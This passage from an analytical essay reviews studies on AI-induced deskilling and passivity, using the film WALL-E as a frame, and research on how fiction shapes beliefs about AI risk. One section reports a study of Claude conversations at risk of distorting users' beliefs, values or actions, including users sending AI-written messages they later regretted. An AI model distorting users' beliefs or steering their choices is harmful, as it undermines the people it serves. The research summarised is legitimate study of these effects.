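The passengers in *WALL-E* are passive as well as ignorant, and one who falls out of his chair waits for a robot to help. The nearest measurement of this passivity comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people. Participants in the AI groups could use GPT-5, which had already been given each problem and its solution, so they only had to type "answer?" to get the answer. After several problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more. Participants could skip any problem, and they lost no money for skipping or answering wrongly.

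| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without help: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but someone weak at fractions could pass that check by copying from the AI. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing people before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the reading experiment, both differences were significant.

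The idea that AI makes people give up is therefore plausible, but less certain than the idea that they do worse once they lose it. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. People used to instant answers may find ordinary effort unusually tiring, and they may not discover what they can do if they never struggle alone. A third possibility is that people were annoyed to lose a tool halfway through a dull task for which they would be paid anyway. The researchers tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasted.

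Shen and Tamkin found a cruder sign of dependence in their pilot studies. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite a stricter warning. The participants were online workers doing a paid task, so these results may show only that cheating was easy.

### Letting AI decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for deference more serious than the passengers' obedience to fashion. They used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for the risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions.

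Each of these kinds of risk was severe in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

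Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest and appeared to send its messages almost word for word. A few later regretted such messages, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500, the researchers found signs that the user had acted against their own values. The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to complain. Among conversations that users rated, risky ones also became more common over the year to late 2025, but the people giving ratings may have changed over that time.

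Each conversation records a single moment, so the study cannot show whether anyone became less able to decide things alone. Sharma and colleagues also do not think losing a skill always disempowers a person. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost very little. The loss matters when people need the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values, or to act on those judgements.

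By this standard, forgetting how to subtract fractions looks much less serious than losing the ability to decide whether to end a relationship. Liu and colleagues would object that a child who skips fractions may never reach algebra. That is a fair point about children, but their participants were adults.

### Noticing the loss

People may not realise that they are losing a skill. Students in the Turkish trial who used AI scored well in practice, which gave them reason to think they were learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that they overestimated how much they had learned, even the high achievers.

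The decline would be even harder for a doctor to see. A doctor who did 40 unaided colonoscopies in three months would find adenomas in about 11 patients at the old Polish rate and about nine at the new one. She couldn't tell a patient whose adenoma she had missed from one who had none, and a difference of two could easily be luck. Budzyń and colleagues had too few examinations per doctor to measure individual changes reliably, so they combined records from all 19 doctors.

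In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI reported learning less than those who didn't, and a few described themselves as lazy or admitted to gaps in their understanding. But they gave these answers just after a quiz had shown them what they didn't know, and most jobs don't include such a quiz. In a survey cited by Scientific American, 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, whereas the *Axiom*'s passengers show no such concern.

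### What people can do about it

How people use AI seems to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers in their study at work and sorted those who had AI into six groups by how they used it.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
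| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The two people in the last row also let AI write their code, but they then checked that they understood it. With only two people, the 86% is weak evidence by itself. The programmers also chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. People who said they used AI mainly for direct answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. They too had chosen how to use AI.

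The Turkish trial is stronger evidence that design matters, because the researchers did assign students to the chatbot that gave hints. A school or employer could choose a version like that. But students who want to finish their homework may prefer a chatbot that gives answers, and they can usually find one on their phones. In the article that Scientific American republished, Mori said of medicine that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

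The captain in *WALL-E* uses AI in one of the better ways. When the robot WALL-E leaves dirt on his hand, the captain asks the ship's computer what it is, then has it define one word after another, from "Earth" to "dancing". The computer could have taught him at any point in his life if he had thought to ask.

### How well the film matches

| The passengers in *WALL-E* | Closest measurement | How close it comes |
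|---|---|---|
| Never learned their ancestors' skills | Bastani and colleagues; Shen and Tamkin | People learned less about one school topic or one software library |
| Wait for help when something goes wrong | Liu and colleagues | Some people skipped more problems just after losing AI |
| Let machines make choices for them | *Who's in Charge?* | Severe risks appeared in few conversations |
| Recover when they need to | Pedersen and colleagues | Trained doctors showed no clear lasting loss |
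| Are too weak to walk | None of these studies | No one measured bodily strength |
| Have no work to do | None of these studies | Participants were working, studying or doing paid tasks |
| Do not run their own ship | None of these studies | No one measured control over an institution |

The studies offer some support for the film's picture of lost learning, but almost none for its best-known images, the weak bodies and floating chairs. Those images owe a good deal to what Stanton heard about weightlessness, and nobody has found that a chatbot has a comparable effect. The film also connects weakness with idleness, whereas the doctors and programmers in the studies were busy professionals who used AI to do their jobs, and an employer might well praise them for using it.

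Bainbridge's operator fits what researchers have measured better than a passenger in a floating chair does. The operator is at work and officially in charge, and may look competent until the machine stops. Someone who expects enfeeblement to look like *WALL-E* could easily miss it in a hospital or software company where output is rising.

The other large difference is time. Liu and colleagues' participants used AI for minutes, and the Polish doctors for about three months, while the film covers seven centuries. The measured losses can't simply be multiplied to cover a longer period, since a fall of six percentage points every three months would take the Polish doctors' detection rate below zero in little more than a year. Losses might level off, disappear as people adapt, or grow as teachers who never learned a subject try to teach it to others. None of the studies followed people for long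 enough to tell.

### From individual skills to a society

Even a large and lasting loss of individual skill would not show that a society could no longer govern itself. Liu and colleagues go too far in describing their results as cognitive evidence for a "gradual disempowerment" hypothesis. They showed that some people did worse at fractions and reading after using AI, but did not test anyone's influence over society.

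A society also does not need everybody to have every skill. Suppose a country has 10,000 engineers who can restart its power grid by hand and needs 500 of them in an emergency. If reliance on AI makes half of them incapable, the country still has ten times as many as it needs. But if power companies stop training new engineers, it may have none in forty years, even if no engineer ever loses any skill. A test of the average engineer's skill would show a decline in the first case, where the country still has enough engineers, but not in the second, where it is running out of them.

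Self-government also depends on abilities that these studies barely measure, such as judging a budget, spotting a minister's lie or organising an opposition party. Of the abilities they do measure, reading comprehension is probably the closest to these. People could keep all of these abilities and still lose influence if governments and companies no longer needed their work.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI systems replace people, teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the people in those teams routinely let AI make judgements for them, more and more important work could reflect values that nobody on the team holds, even without anyone becoming less skilled. The conversations with Claude show that some people defer in this way, but not that such teams win business or that their work drifts from what people want.

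*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies a gap in the evidence on how AI affects learning. Controlled trials can measure learning but involve few people, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learn. Students tend to score higher on assignments where AI is available than in supervised exams without it, but this can't be attributed to AI alone, because exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and pressure.

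Researchers could narrow this gap by following the same people for years, recording how they use AI and regularly testing them without it. That would resemble the monitoring of literacy, numeracy and attention that Critch and Krueger proposed. To learn whether any decline threatened self-government, they would also have to study institutions. They could examine, for example, whether a city council whose staff rely on AI can still find and correct an error in its own budget.

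## What stories do to their audiences' beliefs about AI

People who disagree about citing *WALL-E* often disagree about how films affect viewers. Yudkowsky thinks films distort people's judgement even when everyone knows the plot is invented. Dai thinks readers can get ideas from fiction that they would otherwise miss. Some people who consider the danger from AI overblown go further than Yudkowsky and say that a century of robot stories produced the fear. Researchers have tested several such claims on audiences, but hardly ever with a story about comfortable disempowerment.

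### Whether fiction produced the fear

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast said about AI's risks between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and the chain of premises supporting it, then grouped the chains that relied on the same mechanism.

On existential risk, 87 of the guests' conclusions were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. Only two speakers, with one chain of reasoning each, blamed fiction for public fear. They argued that a century of robot-takeover stories has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step, and that people also overestimate how intelligent and human robots are. On this view, the fear comes from culture rather than a rational assessment of the danger. Ten optimists made the more common argument that superintelligence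 is not coming soon.

Pessimists did not rely much on film plots either. Four described machines that turn on their makers, like Frankenstein's monster or Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*, while twelve argued that a superintelligence would have goals with no place for people. Only one speaker argued that dependence on AI could make humanity forget how to maintain its civilisation. Guests discussed dependence and lost skills in 115 conclusions but seldom treated them as a threat to human survival.

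These counts come from podcast guests, who are far from representative of the public, and they show only the reasons people give. A guest who feared AI because of a childhood film would probably give a better reason on air, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their views. Experts seem rarely to argue that fiction produced the fear of AI, but it could still have produced the public's fear. Even then, the danger might be real, since people can acquire a justified fear from a bad source.

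### What people take from stories in general

In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published four experiments on "transportation", their term for being absorbed in a story. In one of the stories, "Murder at the Mall", a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Readers who felt more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. These readers also noticed fewer false notes when asked to look for them.

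Agreement might cause absorption, since someone who already fears psychiatric patients may find the story more gripping. To address this, Green and Brock's last experiment, with 258 people, gave some readers instructions that made it harder to get lost in the story. Those readers held beliefs matching the story less strongly. It generally made no difference whether the researchers called a story fact or fiction, which supports Yudkowsky's impression that knowing a plot is invented does not stop it from influencing people's beliefs.

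In 2003, Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger tested how stories affect knowledge rather than attitudes. Participants read short stories containing claims about the world, some of them false, and later took a general knowledge quiz. People who had read a false claim were more likely to give it as their answer, and they often believed they had known it before the experiment. Reading correct claims also helped people answer correctly.

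Andrew Butler and his colleagues found a similar effect with popular history films in 2009. Students who read an accurate text and watched a film that contradicted it often repeated the film's mistake a week later. A specific warning about the mistake greatly reduced these errors. If this carries over to forecasts, a speaker who mentions *WALL-E* should say that the captain has a switch that turns off the ship's ruler and that a real society might have no such switch, rather than just adding that it is only a film.

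Forecasts may affect beliefs differently. A reader has little reason to question a passing remark about geography, but may stop and think about a prediction that humanity will lose control of its institutions.

In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard combined the results of experiments on narratives. The correlation between exposure to a narrative and agreement with it was 0.17 for beliefs (37 studies, 7,376 people) and 0.19 for attitudes (40 studies). A correlation of 0.17 means that a typical person who has read a story agrees with its message more than about 63% of those who have not read it, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

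This average effect is modest, and it covers true accounts as well as fiction. Braddock and Dillard got mixed results when they checked whether fictional narratives worked differently. The actual average could be smaller, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect.

Yudkowsky's case against films drew on findings that a glimpse of a single word can shift people's estimates, but other laboratories have since failed to reproduce several well-known results of this kind. There is much better evidence that people absorb beliefs from a story they have followed with interest than that the mere mention of a story sways them.

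### Experiments with killer robots

The political debate over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, is full of references to *The Terminator*. Paul Scharre, who has written a book on these weapons, asked whether people would fear them if James Cameron had never made the films (quoted in ICDS, 2018). Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public.

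Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested this accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority in 2018. They used the term "killer robots" for the weapons in only some versions of the questions. They also asked everyone which science fiction films and programmes they had seen, and put these questions first for half the sample so that robots from films would be fresh in their minds.

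Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and answering questions about films first increased this difference, but only among the most devoted viewers. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words, and Young and Carpenter concluded that most of the opposition came from legitimate worries about the weapons.

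The result for devoted viewers is hard to interpret because they chose for themselves what to watch. People who enjoy stories about dangerous machines may already have been warier of such machines. Surveys on other technologies, including gene editing and AI in general, have linked watching science fiction with more support for those technologies, which conflicts with the idea that the genre simply makes people afraid.

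The result for everyone else does not fully answer Scharre's question either. By 2018 almost any American adult would have known what a killer robot was, so reminding people of the *Terminator* films does not show what they would think if the films did not exist. The survey is, however, evidence against the narrower charge that campaigners frighten people with a label. Carpenter's earlier polling also found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not depend on whether the question used the words "killer robots".

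Appel and co-authors showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Using a whole film makes their experiment unusually relevant to *WALL-E*. Participants who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward, which was associated with a stronger sense of connection between such robots and themselves. This supports defenders of fiction, who say that it makes strange technologies easier to grasp. But the robot was fictional, and viewers can form a clear idea of a machine that no engineer knows how to build.

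### Experiments with texts about AI

The two podcast guests who blamed fiction also blamed the habit of seeing machines as people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) states that decades of science fiction have reinforced this habit, but does not test this claim. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests the related idea that describing AI in human terms changes what people believe about it.

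In the main comparison, 718 Americans each read seven or eight pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems. One version of the chatbot text included a remark that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. On 12 of the 13 measures, the evidence favoured the wording having little or no effect. It was inconclusive on whether the wording changed beliefs about AI's ability to match human teachers.

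A separate group of 97 people read the researchers' "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They came to see AI's effect on society less positively, and the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, for which the ratio was 37.

The contrast suggests that people respond more to the claims in a text than to whether it makes machines sound human. The contrast is less clear than it looks, though, because Hou and colleagues measured the Doomsday effect by comparing readers with their own earlier answers, so some of the change could have come from spending half an hour thinking about AI. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading.

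The Doomsday result on fear of losing control was inconclusive. One of the questions was whether people might become unable to turn off very advanced AI. A reader who had come to fear gradual disempowerment because of the packet could reasonably answer no, since in that scenario people may still be able to turn the machines off but depend on them too much to do so.

Critics also worry that dramatic warnings crowd out concern for problems that already exist, such as bias and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or praised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms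 than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. But a parliamentary committee with ten sitting days does have a fixed amount of time, and the experiments did not measure how institutions divide theirs. The experiments also used headlines rather than stories. A headline has no characters to care about and takes a few seconds to read, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of a two-hour film.

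### From stories to policy

Some scholars argue that shared visions of the future shape what governments do, regardless of whether they change individual readers' beliefs. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three texts they consider typical of their camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen says that more technology can solve any material problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and the freedom to refuse harmful systems.

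Oldenburg and Papyshev examine what future each text imagines, who wins and loses in it, what part technology plays and how much people can change the outcome. They conclude that such visions narrow the range of policies that seem possible. Central control looks necessary to people who expect extinction, while regulation looks like an obstacle to those who expect abundance.

This evidence is interpretive. A careful reading can identify a text's assumptions and the policies that fit them, but it cannot establish that an official read the text, believed it and then voted differently. Oldenburg and Papyshev write only of a "potential" to enter policymaking. The influence could also run the other way, since an investor who dislikes regulation has a reason to prefer a vision in which regulation is the enemy.

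Their general claim is also somewhat stronger than their own reading supports. They say all three narratives treat the path of AI as predetermined, but they describe the third institute as seeing AI as something people can reshape or reject. And the three texts are manifestos, with arguments and demands, so we could not learn much about the influence of *WALL-E* from theirs.

Fieldwork studies the people who make or press for policy more directly. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter observes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. She interviewed leading advocates in the campaign against autonomous weapons and attended its key events. Work like this can establish whether campaigns use film references and what they hope to gain from them, but it cannot show what would have happened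 without the films.

Her polling suggests a way to influence policy that experiments on individuals would not detect. The term "killer robots" did not change public support for a ban, but it did seem to affect how the media covered the campaign. A minister who has to answer reporters' questions about killer robots may act on the issue even if no voter has changed their mind.

*WarGames* (1983) is probably the clearest case of a film influencing computer policy. In it, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts that President Reagan saw the film and asked his top general whether such a thing could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. The following year, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

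One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, but it is a good example of fictional insight because Reagan took only a question from the film and asked someone who could find the answer.

### Stories of comfort

No published experiment seems to have tested how *WALL-E*, *The Machine Stops* or any similar story affects people's beliefs about losing control of their society, or compared a story of sudden takeover with one of gradual decline. Bostrom's good-story bias predicts that audiences will overrate the chance of sudden takeover and underrate the chance of gradual decline. That is the prediction most relevant to this debate, and it remains untested.

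Research on killer-robot stories is a poor substitute for research on stories of comfortable disempowerment. The machines in *The Terminator* are obviously doing harm, but someone watching a story about comfort may decide that the people in it are doing rather well. Two other lines of research are slightly more relevant.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. The experiments found no evidence that the stories reduced political trust or people's sense that they can make a difference, but the stories did make people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. A story of comfortable disempowerment might not have this effect, since it may offer no tyrant to rebel against. If so, the choice of story could affect whether worried people join the kind of resistance that Jedlička expects.

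*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised scenarios, written with AI, that make a distant policy risk feel close. Compared with a plain description, they shifted attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations, but attitudes to science funding by only 0.16. Political ideology predicted views on funding much better than views on satellites, which fits the idea that scenarios have more effect where opinions are less settled. This explanation is tentative because the two topics also differ in other ways.

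If it is right, stories about comfortable disempowerment could have a large effect, because few people have a settled opinion on the subject. *WALL-E* also has the advantage that its passengers' habits already look familiar to many viewers, whereas the personalised scenarios had to create that familiarity.

A direct test of how stories affect beliefs about AI would be quite feasible. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose that researchers simulate future technologies, randomly assign people to controlled variations of the future, and measure their responses. They admit that this method faces serious threats to validity, since people may react differently to an imagined future than to a real one. That matters less here, because the test would measure how an imagined future affects beliefs.

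*WALL-E* itself would be difficult to use because too many people have seen it, and it differs from *The Terminator* in music, jokes and intended audience as well as plot. Researchers could instead commission short stories that have the same town, characters and length, and differ only in the features of interest.

| Version | How people lose control | How they live afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and comfortable | Machines seize power in a week | Safe, healthy and entertained |
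| Sudden and harsh | Machines seize power in a week | Poor and frightened |
| Gradual and comfortable | Institutions stop needing people over forty years | Safe, healthy and entertained |
| Gradual and harsh | Institutions stop needing people over forty years | Poor and frightened |
| Argument only | The gradual version's causes, explained without characters or scenes | Safe, healthy and entertained |
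| Unrelated story | They keep control, and AI does not appear | As they do now |

Before reading, participants would see a one-sentence description of each outcome and estimate its probability. This would help to separate the insight a story offers from its effect as false evidence. Dai defends fiction because it brings neglected possibilities to mind, but these participants would already have considered each outcome. If the gradual and comfortable story still raised their estimates more than the argument with the same causes did, they would be treating its characters and scenes as evidence, as Yudkowsky fears.

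Testing Dai's claim would need another group who read the gradual and comfortable story without seeing the descriptions first. A month later, the researchers could ask this group and the people who had read the unrelated story to list ways AI might go badly. If more of those who had read the comfortable story mentioned a comfortable loss of control, and could explain how it might happen, the story would have given them something useful.

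Researchers would have to ask audiences separately about lost skills, lost political influence and whether either would be bad. They should also ask whether people would notice the change in time and whether they could reverse it, because *WALL-E*'s ending is most likely to affect those beliefs.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2 standard deviation shift in beliefs from a story, the study would need about 390 people in each group, four times as many as read the Doomsday packet. The seven groups would total about 2,700 people, only a quarter of the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited to read headlines.
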